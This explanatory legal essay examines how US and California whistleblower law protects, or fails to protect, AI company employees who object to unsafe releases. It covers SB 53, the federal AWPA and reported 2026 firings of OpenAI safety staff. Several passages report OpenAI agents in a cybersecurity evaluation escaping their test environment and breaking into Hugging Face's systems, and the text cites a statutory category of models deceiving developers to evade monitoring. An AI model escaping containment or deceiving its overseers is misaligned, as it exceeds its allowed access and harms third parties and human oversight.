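# Internal dissent, refusal of unsafe work and the limits of whistleblower protection in AI companies

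## Four ways an AI employee can object, and which one the law is built for

Internal dissent in an AI company is whatever employees do when they believe their employer is building or releasing something dangerous. Whistleblower protection is a narrower concept, the part of employment law that forbids employers to punish people for passing certain kinds of information to certain recipients. American whistleblower law developed around workers who discover wrongdoing and tell somebody about it, and much of what a worried AI employee might want to do does not fit that pattern.

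Suppose that Ines runs safety tests at an AI company in California. Three weeks before a new model is due out, her team finds that a user can get past the model's safeguards with only modest effort and get competent help with making a biological weapon. Her managers read the results and decide to release the model anyway. They expect the company's filters to catch most such requests, and they think rival models are about as risky. Suppose also that the release breaks no law.

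Ines can object in four ways. She can report the results to a government agency or to whoever in the company receives such reports. She can argue, in meetings or in writing, for a different decision. She can refuse to do the remaining work on the release. Or she can resign. She may well try several in turn, but they do different things. A report gives information to someone who lacks it, while an argument is aimed at people who may already have it all. If she refuses, the company loses one person's labour and, unless she is hard to replace, releases the model without her. If she resigns, she leaves the project and can no longer see what happens next.

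### At-will employment

What a company may do to an employee who objects depends first on the general rules of employment, which aren't specific to AI. American employees without a contract to the contrary generally work "at will", meaning either side may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. *The employment-at-will doctrine* (Muhl, 2001) dates this rule to the second half of the nineteenth century and explains the traditional argument for it, that an employer should be as free to dismiss a worker as she was to leave.

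On that reasoning, an employee who disagrees with her employer can resign and needs no other remedy. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in 1981, saying that large companies had made their workers' skills so specialised that they could not easily sell them elsewhere. AI researchers can probably find another job more easily than those workers could, but their pay makes it hard to leave. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity.

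Employers can dismiss workers without a reason by default, so an employee seeking protection has to find an exception that applies. Union contracts and civil rights statutes from the 1960s onward provide some exceptions, and judges have created others. The most widespread of the judge-made exceptions is the public-policy exception, which bars an employer from dismissing someone for a reason that violates an established state policy. It began in California in 1959 with the case of Peter Petermann, a union official whose employer told him to lie to a legislative committee and fired him the day after he told the truth. Muhl counted 43 states with some version of the exception in October 2000.

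How far the exception reaches depends heavily on the state. In Illinois, a man who told the police about a co-worker's suspected crimes could sue over his dismissal even though no statute had required or invited him to come forward. Two years later, Wisconsin's highest court confined the exception to policies evident in existing law and held that an employee has no claim merely because the conduct was "praiseworthy" or benefited the public. New York's highest court refused to create the exception and left the matter to the legislature. Ines, who objects to a lawful release, would have a better chance in Illinois, but even there she could not be confident of protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that a whistleblower often cannot predict, even with a lawyer's help, whether this judge-made protection will apply.

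### The five parts of a whistleblower statute

Statutes offer more certainty, but legislatures have written them piecemeal. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, estimated in TechTarget's June 2024 article *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws* that there were about 60 federal whistleblower statutes, on subjects from meat safety to tax evasion. No single federal law covers private-sector workers in general. Each statute has to settle the same five matters.

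Whistleblower statutes almost always cover ordinary employees like Ines, but they may not cover contractors, unpaid advisers or outside testers. This gap is bigger in AI than in most industries because AI companies rely on outsiders for a large share of their safety testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, treats the coverage of contractors as a central question. It also notes a drawback of covering them, which is that developers may have to build extra reporting channels for people who are not on their staff.

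Subject matter gives her far more trouble. Most statutes list violations of law. Some add dangers to the public, whether or not anyone has broken a rule: Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments on an earlier version of the governor's report, point to the statute for federal employees and the one in Illinois, both of which extend to a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. California's general whistleblower statute has no such addition. The Institute for Law & AI nonetheless ranks it as the most important existing protection for people at frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most powerful models, because most of those firms have their headquarters in the state. (SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and the AWPA, a federal bill, both reach beyond lawbreaking to certain dangers.)

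Protection also depends on who receives the report, but it is not limited to reports to the authorities, as a common summary claims. The California statute also protects an employee who reports a violation inside her own company. In government employment, even a disclosure to the press can qualify. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit held that the federal employees' statute protected a police chief's remark to a *Washington Post* reporter, so Ganz and Koch are too sweeping when they describe protection for public disclosure as unprecedented in the United States.

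The correction helps Ines less than it might seem to, because an internal report still has to concern a listed subject. If she tells her director that the company has unlawfully deceived a regulator about the test results, she is reporting a violation, and California law forbids the company to punish her for it. That statute does not protect her for arguing, even in the same meeting, that the release is a mistake.

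An employee usually keeps her protection if her belief rests on an honest mistake about the facts. Ganz and Koch describe the standard as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances, and the Illinois statute requires good faith.

Finally, an employee whose employer retaliates can typically sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or her old job back. These remedies can come too late for an engineer on a work visa, who may lose the right to stay in the country along with the job while the claim proceeds. They also help only the employee, so Ines could win her case without delaying the release.

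### Why a disagreement about risk fits badly

The five parts together suit a person who reports a hidden fact to somebody able to act on it. The Institute for Law & AI similarly describes AI whistleblower laws as "essentially an information-gathering authority". The best evidence that such laws work also comes from cases where facts were hidden. Ganz and Koch cite figures from other industries showing that whistleblowers brought 40% of frauds to light, against 16.5% for internal audits. People who commit fraud hide it, and hardly anyone defends it once it is in the open. But Ines and her managers have read the same pages and weighed them differently, and the managers have hidden nothing from her.

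She does know something the government does not, so she has something to report. But California's general statute does not apply unless the release violates some law or regulation. The Institute for Law & AI illustrates this gap with almost exactly her situation, in which a model helps with bioweapons and the company releases it anyway. Trade secret law has a similar gap. Since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The company also pays her to find dangerous behaviour in models, and employers can argue that a worker who raises such findings was "merely doing their job" and made no protected disclosure.

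A statute that covers dangers as well as violations would bring her closer, but it still would not protect disagreement alone. The federal employees' statute, in the passage quoted in *Turner v. Good*, excludes communications about lawful discretionary policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes that the communication reveals a violation or a substantial and specific danger. So an employee who thinks a lawful decision is bad has to present it as a danger and show that the danger is substantial and specific.

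The police chief's case illustrates which kind of danger qualifies. Teresa Chambers, who ran the US Park Police, had complained in 2003 that her force was short of money and officers. The court considered how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm was. Her statement that accidents had risen on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four easily met the test, because the harm had already begun. Her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more did not, because a budget figure alone does not show a danger. The court also repeated its earlier guidance that harm arising only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not earn protection, and that distant harm counts for much less than imminent harm.

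AI makes all of this harder, partly because much of what employees fear is legal. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a company could release a model in breach of its own published safety policy without breaking any law. Bullock and Arnold warned against closing this gap by making a breach of company policy the test for protection. Employees at a company with strict policies would then have more to report than employees at a company with none, and the easiest response would be to write weaker policies.

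The fears are also uncertain, and many concern systems that do not exist yet. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) studies how a government might run its own programme to build human-level AI. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that contractors on such a project could easily prove a "substantial and specific danger" when experts disagree so widely about the nature and timing of the risks. But Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, think the same phrase, which the AWPA borrows, suits uncertain risks well, and point out that courts have never taken it to require a catastrophe.

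Each view is right about some warnings. Federal employees have won protection for fears about the future when they gave enough detail. One, a body armour designer, complained that real mines were far more powerful than the threat level in the design instructions. Another objected to putting people without the right training in charge of safety for the transport of nuclear materials, and gave enough detail for the complaint to go forward. Ines, who has test results and a release date, is in a similar position. A colleague who believes that several more years of scaling will produce systems nobody can control has a much weaker case. The severity of the feared harm helps that case, but its likelihood is disputed and its date is unknown.

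Some warnings fall in between. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that current law leaves unclear what would have happened to an employee who saw this coming and told a government body. The danger looks specific enough in hindsight, but it might well have sounded speculative a month earlier.

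The present debate dates from 4 June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had been making departing staff either promise never to criticise the company or give up equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to make that promise. In the letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

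Lawyers disagreed on whether they were right. Kohn thought that someone with a valid concern about a catastrophe could rely on the public-policy exception in state law, which by his count existed in about 45 states. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor, saw little protection in federal law unless the employee could recast the concern as something a statute already covered, such as a lie to investors. Both could be right in principle, but Kohn's confidence is hard to reconcile with courts that take Wisconsin's view of public policy.

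The signatories asked companies for four commitments. Companies would stop using contracts or vested equity to silence criticism about risk. They would set up an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body, and would support a culture of open criticism. They would also not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed. All four commitments concern speech, and the signatories did not ask for a right to decline work or for companies to be required to answer the concerns that people raise.

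## When arguing inside the company is legally protected

Fifteen months later, California addressed part of the signatories' complaint with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law protects some employees who warn of a catastrophe even when nobody has broken a rule, including when they warn their own boss. An argument inside a company can therefore be protected activity, meaning that the employer may not punish the employee for it. But the conditions are narrow, and many disagreements between worried employees and their managers don't meet them.

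The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" and have extra duties. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. Suppose Ines works for a large developer.

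### Who can warn whom under SB 53

SB 53 added three sections to California's Labor Code. Section 1107 contains the definitions, section 1107.1 contains the protection, and section 1107.2 provides that a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. Only a "covered employee" can use the new protection for warnings about danger. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

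Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that harms people or property. The second is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The third is a developer's loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside any test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

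Ines tests models for dangers of this kind, so she is almost certainly covered. Her colleagues' position is less clear. An engineer who guards the company's servers is, in a sense, responsible for preventing the theft of weights, and LawAI points out that a broad reading of the definition could cover a large share of the staff. A narrow reading might cover only the people who work on catastrophic risk. LawAI's lawyers expect most employees whose work relates to safety to qualify, but think a court may have to decide. A company must inform its covered employees of their rights, either through a workplace notice or through a yearly letter that each of them acknowledges. A company that chooses the letter has to decide who should get one, so receiving it is a clue that the company considers an employee covered.

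Early drafts of the bill protected every employee, along with contractors, officers and board members. San Francisco Public Press reports that the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, made or accepted amendments in early September 2025 that narrowed this group. Sunny Gandhi, whose organisation Encode AI co-sponsored the bill, said companies feared bad publicity and the exposure of trade secrets if too many people could claim protection. That worry is reasonable for reports that leave the company, but it is a much weaker reason to limit protection for warnings to a manager, who generally has access to the secrets already. The same definition of who is protected applies to both.

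Section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces in full, lists four recipients: the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Ines's manager and the people above that manager are on the list, but the colleague at the next desk is not. A company lawyer who can investigate complaints but has no responsibility for critical safety incidents may not be on it either, because the lawyer has no authority over Ines and may not be a covered employee. If she posts her warning in a company-wide chat channel, it will reach some people on the list and many who are not, and the section does not settle whether the warning is then protected.

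She also needs "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports. LawAI notes that the anonymous internal process large developers must run has an easier standard, because it is open to any covered employee who reports in good faith. An employee could use that process properly and still have no claim under this section if someone identified her and punished her.

Section 1107.1 makes it hard to argue that a safety tester's report of a danger is unprotected because reporting it was part of her job. The new protection for warnings about danger covers only people whose job includes dealing with these risks. If a court excluded the reports they make as part of that job, the protection would cover almost nothing.

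### How large the danger has to be

A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". Section 1107 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

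The model also has to cause the harm in one of three ways. It can give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It can, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it can escape the control of its developer or user.

Ines's fear about biological weapons falls squarely under the first of these, even if her managers are right that rival models are about as risky. The statute excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form, but only if they can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". That would include a published textbook but not a competitor's chatbot.

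The text of SB 53 protects covered employees who give warnings before any harm has occurred. A covered employee may report a danger, and a catastrophic risk need only be "foreseeable". The San Francisco Public Press concluded that the law mostly protects employees only once harm has occurred. It treated the four critical safety incidents, three of which involve actual harm, as the list of things an employee may report, but the Labor Code uses them to define which employees are covered. When the newspaper asked Wiener in November 2025 whether the law protected warnings given before any harm, he correctly said he thought it applied "before or after".

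Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, made a better objection in the same article. She said an employee would need a crystal ball to show that a risk would cause at least the required amount of damage. Reasonable cause is enough, so the employee doesn't have to prove this, but she does have to consider possible casualties before she knows whether she can safely speak. LawAI expects this to discourage people, and notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify. A model that threatened hundreds of people through separate events might not qualify either, because the deaths would not arise from a single incident.

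The limits are especially tight for cyberattacks. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company whose routine tests show that users can talk a new model into planning and executing attacks that would do tens of millions of dollars of damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company releases the model with added safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around. SB 53's danger provision would probably not protect an employee who warned about this. The damage would be far below the statute's billion-dollar threshold. Even if the infrastructure failure injured more than 50 people, which is the other threshold, the statute covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and here a human user would be directing the attack.

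OpenAI's agents acted on their own when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which meets the oversight condition. But an employee who had predicted exactly that break-in, and nothing worse, would have struggled to show the required risk of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

### Reports of lawbreaking inside the company

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, and it covers employees in every job and industry. Subdivision (b) protects an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law to a government agency, to a person with authority over her, or to another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct it. The statute does not cover contractors, although LawAI thinks one who works full-time for a single company on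 a long contract might persuade a court to treat her as an employee.

SB 53 extended the reach of section 1102.5 by outlawing more of the conduct that AI employees fear. A large frontier developer must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model before they deploy it. They must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

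An employee who tells her manager that the company has broken one of these rules is reporting a violation of law. She does not have to be a covered employee to be protected, because section 1107.1 expressly preserves other employees' right to report violations of SB 53 under the general statute. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, also read the law as protecting every employee who makes such a report, including inside the company.

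Bommasani and colleagues described a gap in 2025 that let a company breach its own published safety policy without breaking any law. That gap has closed for large frontier developers in California but remains open for smaller ones. As Bullock and Arnold noted in their comments on the governor's report, closing it this way has a drawback, because employees have more to report where the company has promised more. SB 53 reduces the problem by requiring every large developer to publish a framework. But companies still choose much of the wording, and it is hard to show that anyone has broken a vague commitment.

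SB 53 also does not require a company to act on a danger it knows about. Ganz and Koch point out that developers must publish an assessment of catastrophic risk for each model, but need not report the specifics of a risk, update the assessment when a new risk appears, or do anything to prevent the harm. Unless the company's framework promises more, Ines's manager can listen to a fully protected warning and go ahead with the release without the manager or the company violating SB 53.

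### The federal bill and its disputed phrase

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (AWPA, 2025) would be broader than California law in most respects. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, and would not be limited to companies that train the largest models. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

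The bill protects two kinds of report. The first concerns an "AI security vulnerability", which is any lapse that could allow someone to steal state-of-the-art AI technology. The second concerns an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example, whom SB 53 probably doesn't cover, would have a good claim under this bill.

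Oddly, an employee who warns that someone could steal the model does not have to show that the theft would be dangerous or that management has handled the problem badly, while an employee who warns that the model itself could get people killed has to address both the danger and management's response.

Internal reports count under the AWPA if they go to a supervisor, or to anyone working for the employer whom the employee reasonably believes has authority to investigate, end or otherwise act on the misconduct. This test is less strict than SB 53's. The company lawyer would qualify, and an employee who made a reasonable mistake about a colleague's authority would still be protected.

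Courts would probably look to decisions under the federal employees' statute, such as the one about the Park Police chief, to interpret the words "substantial and specific danger". Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, accept that it will probably not protect people who report fears of "highly speculative future harms".

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, urge Congress to delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill, calling it unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They say it would make an employee prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and they expect courts to take years to settle on a definition. Meanwhile, a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

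They somewhat overstate the first point. The bill protects information about conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so she would need reasonable grounds on both matters but would not have to prove either. The other two points are sound, and Ines's case illustrates them. Her managers' response to the danger is the filters, and she and they disagree about whether the filters are good enough. A court would have to examine that dispute before it could decide whether the law protected her for raising it.

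The phrase causes another problem for internal warnings. When Ines first tells her manager what the tests found, the company has not yet failed to respond. Read literally, the bill might protect her second warning but not her first. A court could avoid this result by treating the first warning as information "regarding" a later failure, but that would stretch the wording.

Deleting the phrase would probably do more good than harm, though there is a case for keeping it. Safety testers routinely find dangerous behaviour in models, and companies fix much of it before release. Without some reference to the company's conduct, a tester who got a bad performance review could base a claim on an ordinary test report. To win, however, she would have to connect the review to the report, and a company that had dealt with the danger properly would have had little reason to punish her for finding it.

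Gitau and colleagues also object that the bill covers only violations of federal law. The AWPA would not protect an employee merely because she reported that her company had broken SB 53, even though AI-specific rules are developing faster in the states than in Congress.

### Where the federal proposals stand

As of 8 December 2026, none of the federal proposals was law. The Senate referred the AWPA to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day Grassley introduced it. The House version, H.R. 3460, went to the Committee on Education and Workforce, and Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) recorded no further progress six months later.

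In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues think this gives the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. They also say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but the AWPA as introduced already covers independent contractors.

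Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one. The U.S. House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is another text, dated 8 December. The whistleblower amendment will become law with the defence bill only if both chambers pass a final version that includes it.

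The third proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It was released on 4 June to gather comments before any formal introduction, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Section 113 of the U.S. House's *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026) would forbid retaliation against AI whistleblowers, and it opens in almost the same words as the AWPA. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

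On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. None of the nine sections listed in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) covers whistleblowers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees. The House was generally slow to act on AI legislation. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those eleven bills had reached the floor.

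The FRONTIER Act would still matter to Ines, because it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53 as one of the laws the act targets. If the act displaced SB 53's transparency rules, a company that breached its own framework would no longer violate California law. But the act would also require large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the breach would violate federal law instead. Employees could then report it under section 1102.5, which should survive because the act spares laws of general application. It is harder to predict whether SB 53's separate protection for warnings about danger would survive, since retaliation is not among the subjects on which the act would restrict the states.

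### New York and the European Union

New York took a simpler approach than California. When it enacted its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, it left whistleblower protection to the state's existing statute. According to San Francisco Public Press, that statute protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI adds that it also covers contractors and that significant harm to one person can be enough. An evaluator in New York therefore does not have to estimate whether a danger would injure more than 50 people.

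The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, whether they report inside the company or to authorities. It covers lawbreaking, which makes it closer to section 1102.5 than to New York's law. It also protects the whistleblower's family members. SB 53 does not, and LawAI considers this a serious deterrent to reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

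### Four things Ines might tell her manager

Suppose Ines tells her manager four things before the release. She thinks the tests are too thin. She thinks the release breaks the company's promise, in its published safety framework, to have outside experts test the safeguards of any model able to help with biological weapons. (The earlier supposition that the release breaks no law does not apply to this remark.) She thinks there is a 2% chance that the release will lead to an attack that kills more than 50 people. She also thinks the company is moving too fast.

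| Ines's remark | SB 53 (section 1107.1) | Section 1102.5(b) | AWPA, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The tests are too thin" | Probably not protected on its own | Not protected, unless the law or the framework requires the tests | Unsettled |
| "The release breaks our published framework" | Protected | Protected | Not protected as a breach of state law; unsettled as a poor response to a danger |
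| "There is a 2% chance of more than 50 deaths" | Unsettled | Not protected | Unsettled |
| "We are moving too fast" | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Her remark about the framework is by far the safest. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework, so both California provisions apply, and they protect her even if she has misread the document, as long as her mistake is reasonable. She doesn't need to mention deaths. A colleague in the sales department could make the same remark and rely on section 1102.5. The AWPA, though broader in many other respects, would protect this remark only if she could also present the missing expert tests as a failure to respond to a danger.

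The complaint about thin tests is harder to bring under a whistleblower law. Poor testing is not itself a danger to the public, and no general law sets a standard for it. Ines could bring the complaint within SB 53 by adding what she thinks the tests might have missed, for instance that the model may give expert-level help with a pathogen nobody has asked it about. She would then need reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, which may be difficult when her complaint is that nobody has checked. The AWPA's disputed phrase could help her, because the company already knows from the earlier results that the model can help with a weapon, and inadequate follow-up testing is a natural example of a failure to respond appropriately.

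Ines's 2% estimate is in some ways the most informative of the four remarks, and the law deals with it least well. It satisfies several parts of SB 53's definition, since it concerns a biological weapon, a single attack and more than 50 people. But it is unclear whether a 2% risk is "material" or the danger "substantial", because the statute attaches no probability to either word. The company could reply that Ines's own estimate implies a 98% chance of no such attack. She could answer that a 2% chance of at least 51 deaths means about one expected death from one product release, and that nobody would let an airliner take off at that level of risk. Her answer is better, because a law about catastrophes would protect very little if it ignored unlikely events.

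A court would also ask where the figure came from. If Ines derived it from the test results, the failure rate of the filters and an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, she has some evidence of reasonable cause. Her position is weaker if the figure is only her intuition and equally qualified colleagues would say 0.1%. Under the AWPA she would face the same doubts about probability and would also have to explain why the filters were not an appropriate response. Section 1102.5 applies to the estimate only if the company has told the public something materially different about the risk, in which case she could report the misleading statement as a violation.

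No version of these laws protects the remark that the company is moving too fast. It describes no violation or specific danger, and a manager could hear the same complaint at almost any technology company. Yet it may well be the opinion Ines holds most strongly, and the reason she looked closely at the tests. If she makes all four remarks in one meeting and loses her job a month later, the company can say it dismissed her for constantly complaining about the schedule.

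## Proving that a dismissal was punishment for dissent

A company that dismisses Ines after that meeting is unlikely to admit that her remark about the framework was the reason. She has to prove the connection, and most of the evidence is in the company's files. She must show that she did something the law protects, that her employer knew about it and harmed her, and that her remark contributed to the harm.

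The employee first shows that she engaged in protected activity. She told her manager, who has authority over her, that the release broke the company's published framework, and she had reasonable grounds for thinking so. An email would easily prove what she said. If she only said it aloud, her manager may remember only a complaint about the schedule.

Her employer's knowledge is easy to show if the manager who heard the remark also decided to dismiss her. It is much harder to show if she used the anonymous internal process that SB 53 requires of large developers. If that process works, management doesn't learn her name, and the company can truthfully say it didn't know she had reported anything. Section 1102.5 helps a little because it also forbids an employer to punish someone for a report it believes she has made or may make, but she would still need evidence of that belief.

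Dismissal clearly counts as harm. The AWPA would also cover demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting and harassment. Gitau and colleagues point out that it does not mention immigration status, and they want Congress to treat the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation. Subtler treatment is harder to classify. A company could leave Ines's salary alone but take her off the team that tests the next model, which would stop her from finding the next problem.

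### The contributing-factor test

The causal link is hard to prove because managers often have several reasons for dismissing someone. Suppose Ines's manager was tired of her complaints about the schedule, annoyed that she had filed a report late, and alarmed that she had accused the company of breaking its framework. Some employment laws use a "but-for" test, which would require her to prove that she would have kept her job if she had never mentioned the framework. She would probably fail because there were two other reasons on record.

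SB 53 and section 1102.5 both use an easier test. Ines only has to show that her remark about the framework was, more likely than not, a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, even a minor one. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her for legitimate, independent reasons even without the remark. Ines wins if the evidence leaves real doubt about whether it would have.

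The California Supreme Court explained the difference in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). A paint company's sales representative reported to its ethics hotline that his supervisor was telling him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour. The company later dismissed him, citing poor performance, and a lower court ruled against him because he had not shown that this explanation was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that he didn't need to show this, because his complaint could have contributed to the dismissal even if his performance was also a real reason for it.

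The AWPA would also use the contributing-factor test. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered the same test under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that protects employees who report fraud on shareholders. The court held that an employee does not have to prove that her employer intended to retaliate. So a manager who sincerely thought Ines had become a distraction could still lose if her remark about the framework contributed to that view.

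The employer's defence can still succeed. Complaining about the schedule is not protected activity, so an employer may lawfully dismiss an at-will employee for it. If the company has written warnings from before the meeting, or can show that it dismissed another tester who complained just as often and never mentioned the framework, Ines could lose even though her remark contributed to the dismissal.

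### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager. In its first statement, OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

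Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. By his account, talking to METR was his job, but OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with it. He says the company gave this reason only verbally and did not specify what he had said or when.

In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies having shared any and calls the dismissals pretextual. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department never removed it after she told them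 she no longer needed it and asked them to do so.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to three bodies inside OpenAI, among them its Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied being the source of a September article in *The Information* about how well people could monitor OpenAI's Astra model. They also denied acting improperly in their dealings with METR, and said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They asked OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring and to honour its promise to bring in outside evaluators. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work, and that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

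OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It did not publish the specific violations, but it released an internal memo that it said dated from the day before the researchers went public. In the memo, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

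More details emerged later in October in a *Wall Street Journal* account, summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The inquiry reportedly began with the article about Astra. OpenAI reportedly suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had examined the Hugging Face break-in alongside METR. In September OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and reportedly found that they had set messages to disappear. They maintain that they never shared confidential information outside the company. If the messages no longer exist, neither side can easily prove what was in them.

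Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that they called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and sent 11 sets of questions. Answers were due by 13 November, though such a letter cannot compel them. The Democrats asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

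In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In the opening pages of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's Attorney General blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Those pages cover the attack and the testing that led to it, but do not mention the dismissals.

### Applying the law to the disputed facts

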